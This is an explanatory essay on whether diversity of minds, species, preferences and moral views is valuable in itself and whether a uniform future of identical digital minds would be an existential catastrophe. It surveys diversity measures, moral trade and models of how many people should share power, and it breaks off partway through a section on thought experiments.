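# The value of diverse preferences and species, and whether a uniform future would be a catastrophe

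## What is meant by valuing diversity for its own sake

To value diversity for its own sake is to hold that having many different kinds of things makes a world better, even if the differences are of no use. The idea has a long history in theology and appears in international environmental law, and philosophers who study the long-run future have recently taken it up.

To value diversity for its own sake is to think that it makes a world better apart from any practical effect, such as preventing boredom or increasing resilience. For example, two imaginary worlds might hold the same vast number of people, all with excellent lives. In one, people differ widely in body, personality, interests and achievements. In the other, every person is an exact copy of every other and lives through the same events from birth to death. Someone who cares only about how many people there are and how well their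 lives go has no reason to prefer either world, but someone who values diversity for its own sake prefers the varied one. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft paper on how to rank whole populations, presents a harder version in which every copy is as happy as the happiest person in the varied world, so choosing variety means accepting less happiness. The draft still favors the varied world.

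No society has yet faced this choice in isolation. Forethought notes that institutions that tried to enforce uniformity have also tended to make people worse off, so welfare was always a reason to object. Digital minds could change that. If software can have experiences, which nobody has settled, a future civilisation could search for the design that yields the most welfare from given resources and then run vast numbers of identical copies. The result would be a monoculture, an outcome made up almost entirely of one kind of life or mind. The same technology could also increase diversity. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) observes that biological minds are only a small part of the range of minds that AI could make possible. Much then depends on whether people who had found the best kind of mind would see any reason to make another kind.

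### Variety, balance and disparity

Ecologists, economists and energy analysts all measure diversity, mostly independently. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) compares their usage and finds the same three properties under different names. Variety is the number of types in a group. Balance is how evenly the members are spread over those types. Disparity is how different the types are from one another. Diversity increases when any one of these increases and the other two stay fixed.

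Variety, balance and disparity can rank two systems differently. In Stirling's example, twenty species of beetle have more variety than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from the insects, reptiles and mammals, but the mixed group is the more diverse community because it has more disparity. Balance can also change the ranking. An energy supply that draws 90 per cent of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

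Counting types also requires first deciding what makes two things different. Renewable energy can count as one type, or as six if wind, solar, hydro, tidal, biomass and landfill gas are listed separately. Minds would be even harder to count. A million digital people who differ only in their memory of a home town could count as a million types or, for most purposes, as one.

Diversity is a property of groups, however it is measured. Stirling complains that policy debates often treat it as a quality of some favoured option, when a single option can only add to the diversity of a mix. Baum and Owe (2024) argue in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* that it makes no sense to ask how diverse a frog is, unless the question is about the collection of things inside it, such as its gut microbes, but that a frog and a human together do have some diversity. Nobody in the world of copies, then, need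 lack anything, since each life there goes as well as it would in the more varied world. If something is missing, it is missing only from the world as a whole, and a critic can fairly ask for whom that is bad.

### Instrumental, final and intrinsic value

Variety in a set of tools has instrumental value, or value as a means to something else, because varied tools can do more jobs. It would lose that value if one tool could do every job. Something has final value if it is worth having as an end, and intrinsic value if that final value depends only on its own properties.

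Philosophers need separate terms for final and intrinsic value because something can have the first without the second. Baum and Owe illustrate this with Napoleon's hat, an example from the philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen. One of his roughly 25 surviving hats sold at auction for $1.4 million. Its value is final because people prize it as an end, not for keeping off the rain. But its value is not intrinsic, because an identical hat that Napoleon never wore would be just another hat.

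Baum and Owe argue that diversity can have intrinsic value even though it consists only of relations, because those relations hold among the group's own members. A hat's connection to Napoleon involves something outside the hat, whereas the difference between a frog and a human lies within the pair. Diversity is therefore intrinsic to a group in the way that height is intrinsic to a person. This argument seems sound, but it doesn't settle which of the two values a particular case of diversity has.

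Whether diversity is valuable intrinsically or because of its history affects whether manufactured variety could replace what is lost. Suppose engineers made a set of new species exactly as varied as a set that had died out. If the old set's diversity had intrinsic value, the new set would have just as much of it. But if people rightly prized the old set for its evolutionary history, the new set would lack that value, just as a replica of Napoleon's hat lacks the value of one he wore. The phrase "valuable in itself" covers both kinds of value without specifying how much value diversity has. A person can think that diversity matters in itself and still choose a world of copies because the copies are happier.

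### Diversity of what

The relevant kinds of diversity are those of species, cultures, preferences, moral views and experiences, and arguments for valuing one do not necessarily apply to the others. Valuing the diversity of species is also easy to confuse with valuing wilderness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity Preservation* notes that a farm in a desert can increase the number of species living there. Someone who values diversity for its own sake has to count that as a gain, at least locally, while someone who values wilderness may count the farm as a loss.

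Cultures differ in language, custom and belief, and a culture can disappear without anyone dying if its members join another. Preference diversity is how much the members of a group differ in what they want. Two people with the same preferences may have very different experiences if their circumstances differ. Forethought sorts experiences by features such as their emotional tone, complexity, whether they are visual or auditory, and whether they build or fade over time.

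Moral diversity is the extent to which people hold different moral views or priorities. Moral views are largely views about what is valuable, so someone who values moral diversity for its own sake values disagreement about what is valuable. This is puzzling because anyone confident of a moral view must also think that people who reject it are pursuing worse ends. Baum and Owe raise this difficulty but do not resolve it, and they found no earlier study of whether moral diversity has intrinsic value.

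One kind of diversity can grow while another shrinks, so a forecast that diversity will rise or fall means little unless the kind is specified. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, a plain-language summary of the 2024 paper, Baum imagines a world where everyone shares a first language and each person also has a second language that nobody else speaks. This world has the maximum number of languages, but it no longer has a mix of large, medium-sized and tiny language communities. On Stirling's definition, the even spread of speakers across the second languages is not a loss, because balance adds to diversity. Baum and Owe tentatively prefer a definition that counts differences in the overall pattern as well as differences among the elements.

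### Origins of the idea

The historian Arthur Lovejoy gave the name "principle of plenitude" to the idea, which he traced back to Plato, that the universe contains every kind of thing that could exist. This principle describes the universe but doesn't imply that its fullness is good, a connection the tradition made through theology. In the version that Forethought cites, and associates with Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would want to create many forms of worthwhile life, not only the best one.

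Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argued the point by comparing an angel with a stone. First Things' *Thomas Affirms Difference* reproduces the passage from his commentary on the *Sentences*, a standard theology textbook of the time. Aquinas wrote that an angel is better than a stone, but it does not follow that two angels are better than one angel and a stone. He reasoned that the universe comes closer to perfection by containing more kinds of nature, which fill the different grades of goodness, not more individuals of one kind.

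Aquinas makes a strong claim here, that replacing the second angel with a stone improves the whole even though the stone is worse than the angel. A more cautious view would use diversity only to choose between outcomes that are otherwise equally good. Baum and Owe disagree with each other on this point. One of them holds the cautious view, while the other would give up a little of other values to get more diversity.

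*Value and population size* (Hurka, 1983) sets out a related secular idea: principles on which extra people add more value to a small population than to a large one. These principles can be extended to diversity by counting each kind of thing separately, so that the first member of a new kind adds more value than the thousandth member of an old one.

In the preamble to the 1992 United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity, the parties declare themselves conscious "of the intrinsic value of biological diversity" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) and list nine other kinds of value, from ecological and genetic to recreational and aesthetic. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified the treaty. Because the preamble gives no argument that diversity has intrinsic value, its wording is poor evidence for that claim, though it is good evidence that governments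 will assent to it.

Most later writers asked the question about species, or about social groups such as races and cultures. Baum and Owe asked it about diversity in general, much as a utilitarian says that all pleasure is good, not just certain pleasures. While surveying the value of nonhuman things, they had noticed that little had been written on the subject. After reviewing existing arguments and working through three thought experiments, they conclude that many types of diversity have some intrinsic value, though perhaps a weak one. They base this on their own moral intuitions, which they admit are sometimes unclear or conflicting.

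### Existential catastrophe

A uniform future could be a loss without being a catastrophe in the sense that matters to people who study the long-run future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord includes in "humanity" any new moral agents that humans may give rise to, and he counts effects on other animals and the environment towards the value at stake.

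An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that permanently destroys most of the value the long-run future could have had. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys ways to make this notion precise, including defining it as the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Most examples in the literature are losses of welfare, but she allows in a footnote that a large enough loss of some other value could also count. If diversity is valuable for its own sake, a large enough loss of diversity could therefore be an existential catastrophe.

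Only a permanent loss counts as an existential catastrophe, which excludes many serious harms. In 2002 Bostrom classed threats to the Earth's biodiversity as "endurable" risks, alongside recessions and moderate global warming. Ord likewise excludes new dark ages for humanity or for nature, though he thinks they would be terrible. He writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". A thousand years of uniformity would therefore not qualify if people could later become diverse again.

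A loss of diversity can be too small to count as an existential catastrophe and still outweigh a risk of one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 per cent, partly by reducing cultural and moral diversity. A 5 per cent loss is not an existential catastrophe, but on these invented figures the world government is still the worse choice, because it guarantees 95 per cent of the value while the alternative offers a 99 per cent chance of all of it.

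Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's other categories include futures in which everyone could be happy. His 2002 paper calls one such category a "shriek", in which some advanced successor to humanity arises, but as "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, writes instead of "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches mature technology but can never achieve more than a small part of the value open to it. One of his examples is a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient, which he does not name. Elsewhere in the paper, he uses biodiversity as an example of something that may or may not have final value, and for simplicity he assumes that two similar lives are worth exactly twice as much as one. On that assumption, a world of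 copies loses no value by its sameness, so diversity cannot be the missing ingredient, though it could be if each further copy added less value than the one before.

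## How to measure the diversity that could be lost

Anyone who thinks that a second copy of a life is worth less than the first needs a measure of diversity to say how alike two lives must be before the second counts for less. Ecologists and economists have built several such measures, mostly for species. Almost all of them give a world of exact copies the lowest possible score, but their scores differ for less extreme cases, such as a future that keeps a few specimens of every old kind among a vast number of copies.

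A small example shows the differences. Suppose a population has three types: a common ant (a), a rare ant (b) and a monkey (c). The common ant makes up 98 per cent of the population, and the rare ant and the monkey 1 per cent each. The two ants are 2 units apart on some scale of difference, and the monkey is 10 units from either ant.

### Types and their shares

The simplest measure is the number of types, which ecologists call species richness. Here the count is 3. It would also be 3 if the shares were equal, and it would stay at 3 until the last monkey died. The count also doesn't depend on how different the types are. The legal scholar Livermore (2024) points out in *Valuing Diversity* that two species of ant count as two types, and so do an ant and a primate.

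Entropy brings in the shares. Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, is the average surprise at learning which type a randomly chosen member belongs to, where the surprise for a type with share p is −ln p. The ants and the monkey have an entropy of 0.11, against 1.10 if their shares were equal. Those figures are hard to read as amounts of diversity, so ecologists often convert them into Hill numbers. A Hill number is an effective number of types, meaning the number of equally common types that would get the same score:

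D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The higher the order q, the less rare types count. At q = 0 every type counts fully, and the Hill number is the number of types, 3. At q = 1, where the formula works only as a limit, the Hill number is the exponential of Shannon entropy, about 1.12. At q = 2, it is 1 divided by the chance that two members drawn at random belong to the same type. That chance is 0.98² + 0.01² + 0.01², or 0.9606, so the Hill number is about 1.04, barely above the value of 1 for a population with a single type.

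Effective numbers are most useful for measuring how much diversity has been lost. Suppose there are twenty islands, each with twenty equally common species that live nowhere else, and nineteen of the islands sink. The Gini–Simpson index, a popular measure equal to the chance that two randomly chosen individuals belong to different species, falls from 0.9975 to 0.95, which looks like a loss of about 5 per cent. Hill numbers, which are effective numbers, fall from 400 to 20 at every order, a loss of 95 per cent. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold argue for effective numbers because percentage changes in them make sense, and anyone asking whether "most" of the world's diversity has gone needs a measure with that property.

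Someone still has to choose the order, q, and that choice can determine whether diversity appears to have risen or fallen. On a coral reef off Roatán in the western Caribbean, surveyors found three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996, but the corals had become more evenly spread. The reef had therefore lost diversity at order 0 but gained the equivalent of two or three species at order 1 and above. Because of this, Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting diversity against q and comparing whole curves. If one community's curve is higher throughout, that community is more diverse regardless of how much weight rare types get. The curves often cross, as they did for at least 53 of 120 pairs of seabed sites off Norway.

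### Allowing for similarity

Hill numbers treat any two types as having nothing in common, so six species of barnacle come out as diverse as six wildly different species. Leinster and Cobbold remove this assumption by asking the user for a similarity between each pair of types, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Each type then has an "ordinariness", which is how similar it is on average to a member drawn at random. Where Z is the table of similarities and (Zp)ᵢ is the ordinariness of type i, their formula is

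D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

and it gives back the Hill numbers if every similarity between different types is 0.

If similarity falls linearly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 10, the ants have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and the monkey has a similarity of 0 to both. Accounting for similarity lowers the total at order 0 from 3 to about 2.00, because the rare ant adds almost nothing to a population with so many similar ants, while the monkey adds 1. At order 2, the total is 1.02.

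Accounting for similarity between species can change which of two communities ranks as more diverse, as well as lower their measured diversity. For one subfamily of butterflies in the Ecuadorian rainforest, the canopy is at least as diverse as the understorey at every order if all species are treated as totally different. But 142 of the 196 canopy butterflies belong to one genus. When Leinster and Cobbold set the similarity of species in the same genus at 0.5, the understorey became more diverse for orders above about 1. They admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but argue that other taxonomic models are just as arbitrary and that treating all species as totally different ignores taxonomic information.

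The method also largely removes the problem of how finely to divide types, which arose with the million digital people who differ only in their memory of a home town. Suppose a community has three species with shares of 10, 30 and 60 per cent, and taxonomists split the largest into two equal halves. If the measure ignores similarity, diversity at the highest order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although nothing in the community has changed. If the two new species are 0.9 alike, it rises only to 1.75. A million near-identical people would likewise count as little more than one, however they were classified. At order 2 the measure doesn't need types at all, because it is 1 divided by the average similarity of two members drawn at random. Ecologists can therefore use it for gut microbes, which nobody has fully sorted into species.

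An even spread need not be the most diverse once similarity counts. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, study which mix of shares gives the most diversity. For the ants and the monkey, equal thirds score 1.96 at order 2, but giving each ant about 26 per cent and the monkey 47 per cent scores 2.11. Stirling's rule that more balance means more diversity therefore needs a qualification, because evening out the shares can give more to near-duplicates and less to something more distinctive.

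### Distances between types

The economist Martin Weitzman took the distances between types as his starting point and left the shares out. He proposed his measure in 1992, and Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve*, restates it for use in conservation. The diversity V of a set S is

V(S) = max over x in S of [V(S without x) + d(x, S without x)]

where the last term is the distance from x to its closest relative among the rest. In words: take out one member, add its distance from its nearest remaining relative to the diversity of what remains, and choose the member that makes the total largest. The calculation repeats on ever smaller sets until it reaches a single type, which gets a fixed starting value. If that value is 0, the two ants alone have a diversity of 2, and the monkey with either ant has 10. All three together have 12. Losing the monkey leaves 2, whereas losing one of the ants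 leaves 10.

When the distances come from an evolutionary tree, V corresponds to the total length of the tree's branches, and an extinction removes the branch unique to that species. Weitzman applied this measure to the fifteen wild species of crane, using the genetic distances between them and experts' guesses at each one's chance of dying out within fifty years. The whooping crane had a 35 per cent chance and the sandhill crane 1 per cent. Yet a small improvement in the sandhill's chance of survival would raise expected diversity more than twice as much as the same improvement in the whooping crane's, because the sandhill has no close relatives and the whooping crane has four.

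Weitzman's measure gives an odder result for the two African crowned cranes, which are closely related to each other but very distant from every other crane. Moving one percentage point of survival chance from the endangered species to the safe one raises expected diversity. The move lowers the probability that both survive from 76.14 to 76 per cent, but it also lowers the probability that both die out from 1.14 to 1 per cent, and losing both would end a whole lineage. Weitzman warns that the result depends on the cost of protecting each species, and that his measure omits beauty and every other direct benefit of cranes.

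Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, adds costs and direct benefits. Noah has a limited budget and must choose which species to board. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains that he can come close to the best possible choice by ranking species by R = (D + U) × ΔP / C, where D is a species' distinctiveness, U its special usefulness or charm, ΔP the improvement in its chance of survival from boarding, and C the cost. A species can therefore earn a place because people find it charming, like the panda, or because it has no close relatives. The rule measures usefulness and diversity separately but adds them together, so somebody has to decide how much charm is worth as much as a unit of distinctiveness.

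Livermore wants to use Weitzman's measure for the diversity of experiences, but describes a different procedure. It starts with any member, repeatedly adds whichever remaining member is nearest to those already chosen, and sums the distances. Both procedures give 12 for the ants and the monkey, but they differ for three points spaced 1 unit apart on a line. Livermore's gives 2, while Weitzman's recursion gives 3 because it takes the distance of 2 between the end points and then adds 1 for the middle point.

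The slip may have improved the measure. In their handbook chapter *Diversity*, the economists Nehring and Puppe observe that under Weitzman's general recursion an object can add more to a large set than to a small one. In the three-point example, an end point adds 1 to a set that holds only the middle point, but 2 to a set that already holds the middle and the other end. Most people who say that variety has diminishing returns mean the reverse. The problem disappears when the two largest of the distances between any three objects are equal, as they are for the ants and the monkey and for any regular evolutionary tree. There is no reason to expect preferences and experiences to fit that pattern.

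### Counting attributes

In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) define the diversity of a set as the total value of all the attributes that at least one member has. Each attribute counts once, however many members share it. In their example, a whale and a rhinoceros share the attribute "being a mammal", so the pair is worth less than the sum of the two species' separate values. An object therefore never adds more diversity to a set than it would to a smaller set within it.

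In the example of the ants and the monkey, suppose being an ant has a weight of 8, each ant's peculiarities 2, and the monkey's features 10. These weights give the same distances as before and a total diversity of 22. Losing the monkey reduces diversity by 10 and losing an ant reduces it by 2, as in Weitzman's recursion. Nehring and Puppe prove that his nearest-relative rule holds whenever attributes nest inside one another like the branches of a taxonomy. The rule fails when attributes overlap, for instance if living in the ocean also counts, because whales share that attribute with sharks but share being a mammal with rhinoceroses.

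Attributes can also capture differences that pairwise distances miss. For example, two groups of four people could be described by four yes-or-no traits, with every pair within a group differing on exactly two. In the first group, each trait has both yes and no answers, while in the second, all four people answer no on one trait. A measure based only on the distances between pairs can't distinguish the groups, but Nehring and Puppe argue that the first is plainly more diverse. Using attributes can require many more judgements, since fifteen crane species allow 32,767 possible attributes, one for each group of species that might share something. A single type can also score highly if it has enough valuable attributes, so a world of copies of one very complex mind could outscore a world of many different simple minds.

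The measures give these results for the same population, before and after an extinction:

| Measure | All three types | Without the monkey | Without the common ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of types | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hill number, order 2 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 2 |
| Similarity-sensitive, order 2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Weitzman's recursion | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Attribute weights | 22 | 12 | 20 |

On the measures that use shares, the death of 98 per cent of the population nearly doubles its diversity. Nehring and Puppe trace this to two ideas of diversity. On what they call the absolute conception, diversity is the richness of what exists, so adding a copy can never reduce it. On the relative conception, diversity is heterogeneity, and adding enough copies of one thing removes almost all of it. If a civilisation kept every existing kind of life in reserves and filled the rest of space with copies of one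 happy mind, it would lose almost all of its relative diversity but none of its absolute diversity. Anyone who objects to that future because it lacks diversity needs a relative measure, and must then accept that destroying most of the copies would be an improvement in that one respect.

### Preferences

The same methods can measure the diversity of preferences once we define a distance between them. A common choice is to count the pairs of options that two people rank in opposite order. Suppose three people have the rankings A>B>C, A>C>B and C>B>A. The first two disagree only about B and C, so their distance is 1. The first and third disagree about all three pairs, so their distance is 3. The second and third agree only about B and C, so their distance is 2. If all three came to share the same ranking, every distance would be 0. The count leaves out how strongly people feel, so a mild preference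 for tea over coffee counts as much as a conviction about how to live.

The next step is to combine the distances between pairs of people into one figure for the group. The obvious choice is the average disagreement between two people drawn at random, where the same person can be drawn twice. For the three people above, it is 1.33 pairs out of a possible 3. This average is a poor guide to how many different things people want, because a group split into two opposing camps can score the same as one with a wide range of views. A group split equally between A>B>C and C>B>A averages 1.5, and so does a group spread evenly over all six possible rankings.

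Counting attributes of rankings works better here. The attributes are the options that somebody ranks first and the pairs of options that somebody ranks in the top two, in either order. The two camps have 2 favourites and 2 top pairs, a total of 4, while the group with all six rankings has 3 of each, a total of 6. A single shared ranking has a total of 2. This count again ignores how many people hold each ranking, so an attribute counts even if only one person's ranking has it. To detect tastes slowly converging while some dissenters remain, a measure also needs the share of people who hold each ranking. Leinster and Cobbold's formula can include these shares if the similarity between rankings is defined to fall as their disagreement rises.

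### When more diversity looks worse

Any of these measures can rise because something bad has happened. The philosopher Mathieu Bouville notes that where most people are clever and healthy, adding stupid and sick people increases diversity, and Sahotra Sarkar makes the same point about adding poverty to a rich population. For example, if health and sickness are the two types, the order-2 Hill number rises from 1.02 when one person in a hundred is sick to its maximum of 2 when half are.

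Baum and Owe reply that these examples concern different amounts of one thing, whereas people who value diversity usually have different types in mind. People who value diverse ecosystems, for example, don't usually want them to vary in how many animals they hold. Baum and Owe add that wealth is mainly useful for what it brings, so a fair test should compare a pair of rich families with a pair in which one is rich and one is poor, when all four families are equally happy. The mixed pair is then not obviously worse. Whether it is more diverse also depends on the definition of diversity. If each family is a type and its wealth determines its share, making one family poor reduces diversity because the shares become less equal.

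The reply works better for poverty than for sickness, because illness varies in type as well as amount. A town with forty diseases has more variety than a town with one. Baum and Owe concede that the diversity of bad things is a separate problem, and they lean towards thinking that three people in agony would be better off, as a group, with one type of pain than with three. Livermore would count variety only among good experiences, which excludes diseases, but using his measure then requires first judging which experiences are good.

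Livermore also shows that the choice of unit can determine whether one world counts as more diverse than another. In his example, two worlds each have three people who live through three periods, and the experiences X, Y and Z occur three times each in both worlds. In the first world, everybody has X, then Y, then Z. In the second, one person has that sequence, another has X, Y, Y, and the third has X, Z, Z. The worlds are equally diverse if we count experiences, but the first has no diversity if we count lives. Livermore prefers to count lives because it is hard to say where one experience stops and the next begins.

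Some critics conclude that measuring diversity is already a value judgement, and Nehring and Puppe cite Stefan Baumgärtner for this argument. Nehring and Puppe also complain that nobody has said what the order q represents, either in the world or in the person choosing it. Leinster and Cobbold largely accept the criticism and write that "diversity is subjective", since it depends on which characteristics someone thinks important. For example, strains of the malaria parasite look nearly identical across the whole genome but very different in the part that determines how the immune system recognises them, so a vaccine researcher has good reason to measure only that part.

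A researcher working on a vaccine has a purpose that determines which features matter. Someone who values diversity for its own sake has no such purpose, so they must choose features based on a view about which differences are worth having. Some comparisons are still not a matter of taste. Replacing a mixed population with exact copies of one member lowers Leinster and Cobbold's measure however much weight it gives to rare types, as long as the original types were less than fully alike. But "half the world's diversity" has no fixed size until someone specifies the features and the weight of rare types, and a person who does so after deciding which losses are terrible can get almost any figure they like.

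## Telling value in itself from usefulness

We can measure how much diversity a species or a way of life adds without knowing why losing it would matter. Diversity is useful in many ways, so someone who regrets its loss may regret only the lost usefulness. To find out whether diversity is also valuable in itself, philosophers imagine cases in which it has no use at all, and to do that they need to know what its uses are.

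### Insurance, option value and exploration

Diversity can work as insurance. Suppose each variety of wheat has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. A farmer who plants one variety loses the whole crop one year in ten. A farmer who plants equal amounts of ten varieties also loses a tenth of the crop on average, but if the varieties fail independently, all ten fail together only once in ten billion years. This works only if the varieties fail for different reasons, so ten varieties that are all vulnerable to one fungus give no protection against it.

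Diversity also has option value, which is the value of being able to decide later. Suppose that clearing a valley would bring a benefit of 10 but wipe out a plant that grows nowhere else. The plant has a 20 per cent chance of yielding a drug worth 40 and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is 8, so clearing the valley looks better than protecting the plant for ever. But if botanists will soon know whether the drug works, waiting is better still, because developers can keep the plant if it does and clear the valley if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth 16 on average, ignoring any loss from delay. That is 6 more than clearing the valley now, and this difference is the option value. It would disappear if engineers could rebuild the plant from records, or if nobody was going to learn anything more about it.

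People with different moral views can together explore more ideas than people who all agree. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, describes a draft paper in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make this case. Society achieves more when some people care intensely about curing cancer and others about helping the homeless or protesting against unjust governments. It also gains when a few people develop unusual moral views. Most of these views will be mistaken, but some will be advances, as the first calls to abolish slavery were. People also do better when they can adopt priorities that suit their temperaments.

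### Hedging and moral trade

Someone who doesn't know what is good can hedge by producing some of each candidate. Suppose bliss and wisdom are equally likely to be the only good thing. If value rises in proportion to resources, spending everything on bliss gives a 50 per cent chance of all the possible value, while splitting the resources equally guarantees half of it. The average is the same, so hedging helps only people who dislike risk. If returns diminish, hedging also raises the average. When half the resources can produce 70 per cent of the possible value, an equal split guarantees 70 per cent, while spending everything on bliss still averages 50.

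In Forethought's draft on ranking populations, the philosopher William MacAskill considers whether people prefer a varied world to a world of copies because they are unsure what is good and want to hedge. He accepts that people who are unsure should sometimes hedge, but he still finds the world of copies worse after allowing for that.

Differences in people's moral views also make some trades possible, which Ord calls moral trade (*Moral Trade*, 2015). In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat, and in return Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty.

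Both accept because each cares more about what they get than about what they give up. Suppose Victoria values Paul's change of diet at 10 and counts her donation as a net loss of 3, after allowing for the good she thinks it does. Paul values her donation at 8 and counts giving up meat as a loss of 2. Victoria then gains 7 from the deal and Paul gains 6, although neither would have made their sacrifice without something in return. In *Ethics trading*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2015) describes a small real trade in which he sometimes passes up meat and a vegan friend eats some cheese in exchange.

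Trade can work even between people who directly oppose each other. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. If the charities are equally effective, the donations cancel out, and both people would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam. If each instead thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each believes the two donations together do as much good as $500 to their own side. They should still trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

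The main practical obstacle is that Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Receipts and money held in escrow can help with the first problem, but a contract can't establish what somebody would otherwise have done. Even so, in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched thousands of voters in different states who wanted to swap votes.

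Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers moral trade on a cosmic scale. If most people want a pleasant, familiar society and a minority wants as much welfare as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and both would get almost everything they want. They would gain less from trade if both wanted to use all the galaxies and valued each extra one as much as the last, unless one use could serve both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might settle for beings who have both. Two people devoted to different gods would find it harder to compromise, although their values look more alike.

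Differences in values also make threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them to extort resources from someone who does. Forethought warns that if bad things count for much more than good ones, even a small share of resources used to carry out such threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

Moral trade is a weaker reason to want moral diversity than it looks. If Paul came to share Victoria's concern for animals, he would give up meat without getting anything in return, so by her standards converting him might well be better than trading with him. Trade helps people who already disagree, but it becomes a reason to preserve their disagreements if nobody can be sure that the people who end up in charge will have the right values.

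### How much moral diversity is useful

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates that about 10,000 to 1 million people should share power over the long-run future if the aim is to get close to the best possible outcome. This assumes they differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do today. The paper is motivated by the worry that AI could concentrate power, through a coup or growing inequality, and so leave fewer value systems among the people in charge.

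One part of the analysis concerns rare people who would use most of their resources to pursue the correct values, whom Forethought calls "bodhisattvas". Rivals also want vast resources but would use them in ways that exclude the bodhisattvas' aims. Everyone else is happy with a good society nearby, so the bodhisattvas and rivals can cheaply buy the distant galaxies. The share of possible value that civilisation achieves is then the bodhisattvas' share of those galaxies. If a proportion p of people are bodhisattvas, a proportion q are rivals, and N people hold power, the expected share is

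p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

where the part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one person of either type. If each type makes up one person in 10,000, the result is about 1 per cent with 100 powerholders, 9 per cent with 1,000, 43 per cent with 10,000 and 50 per cent with 100,000. Beyond that, adding people barely changes the average, because new bodhisattvas arrive no faster than new rivals.

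Powerholders might also pool resources for something they all value a little. Suppose each of them cares most about a private project and values a dollar spent on a shared good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on the project. A deal in which everybody pays for the shared good is then worthwhile only if at least 1,000 people join. Forethought guesses that the fraction could be as low as a millionth, so adding people might keep helping up to a million. A larger group should also reflect better on its values. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, and having a few dozen or a few hundred equals who disagree would mostly solve that problem. A larger group would also be more likely to include someone who argues for a rare view with an important insight, a benefit that Forethought expects to run out at around 10,000 people.

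The analysis lists conflict and coordination problems as drawbacks of moral diversity, but the one it models in detail is the chance of including a "destroyer", someone willing to wreck the future, for example by starting a wasteful race to grab resources in space or by threatening a universe-wide disaster to extort concessions. Suppose one person in 100,000 is a destroyer, and a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. In the example above, the expected share falls to about 39 per cent with 10,000 powerholders, 18 per cent with 100,000 and almost nothing with a million. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage, so it gives this model less weight than the others.

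All these figures depend on guesses. The estimated proportion of bodhisattvas alone ranges from one person in four to one in a million. The members of a small group that seized power would also probably be much more alike than random strangers, so the models may make small groups look better than they are. The models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and assume that the correct moral view has no diminishing returns. For these reasons, the author's overall best guess is that the ideal amount of moral diversity is above the range.

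Still, a million people is only about one in 8,000 of those now alive. If the models are roughly right, the usefulness of moral diversity justifies far more of it than a coup would leave, but gives little reason to go beyond a million powerholders. Someone who values moral diversity for its own sake could see a gain in adding more powerholders.

### Moore's isolation test

The usual way to set usefulness aside comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks which things would still be good if they existed "by themselves, in absolute isolation". A banknote fails the test because it couldn't buy anything if nothing else existed. Elsewhere in the book, Moore imagines two worlds that nobody has ever seen or could see, one extremely beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and asks whether it is irrational to think it better that the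 beautiful one should exist.

Testing diversity this way means isolating a whole group. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so someone who tested a frog and a human separately could miss any value that lies in having both. The test also has to exclude every way diversity is useful. The group must face no shocks, have nothing left to discover and have no outsiders to trade with, and nobody can want a lost member back. We also have to know how good each member is, to rule out valuing diversity as a hedge.

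### The space capsule, the box and the genie

Baum and Owe knew of no earlier work that had applied the isolation test to diversity in any detail, so they devised three thought experiments. In the first, something is about to destroy the universe, and humanity can send out one indestructible capsule. Only cups, balls and shoes are available to put in it. Baum and Owe would send one of each rather than three of the same kind, although nobody will ever see or use them. A second cup seems to them to add less value than the first, and a third even less.

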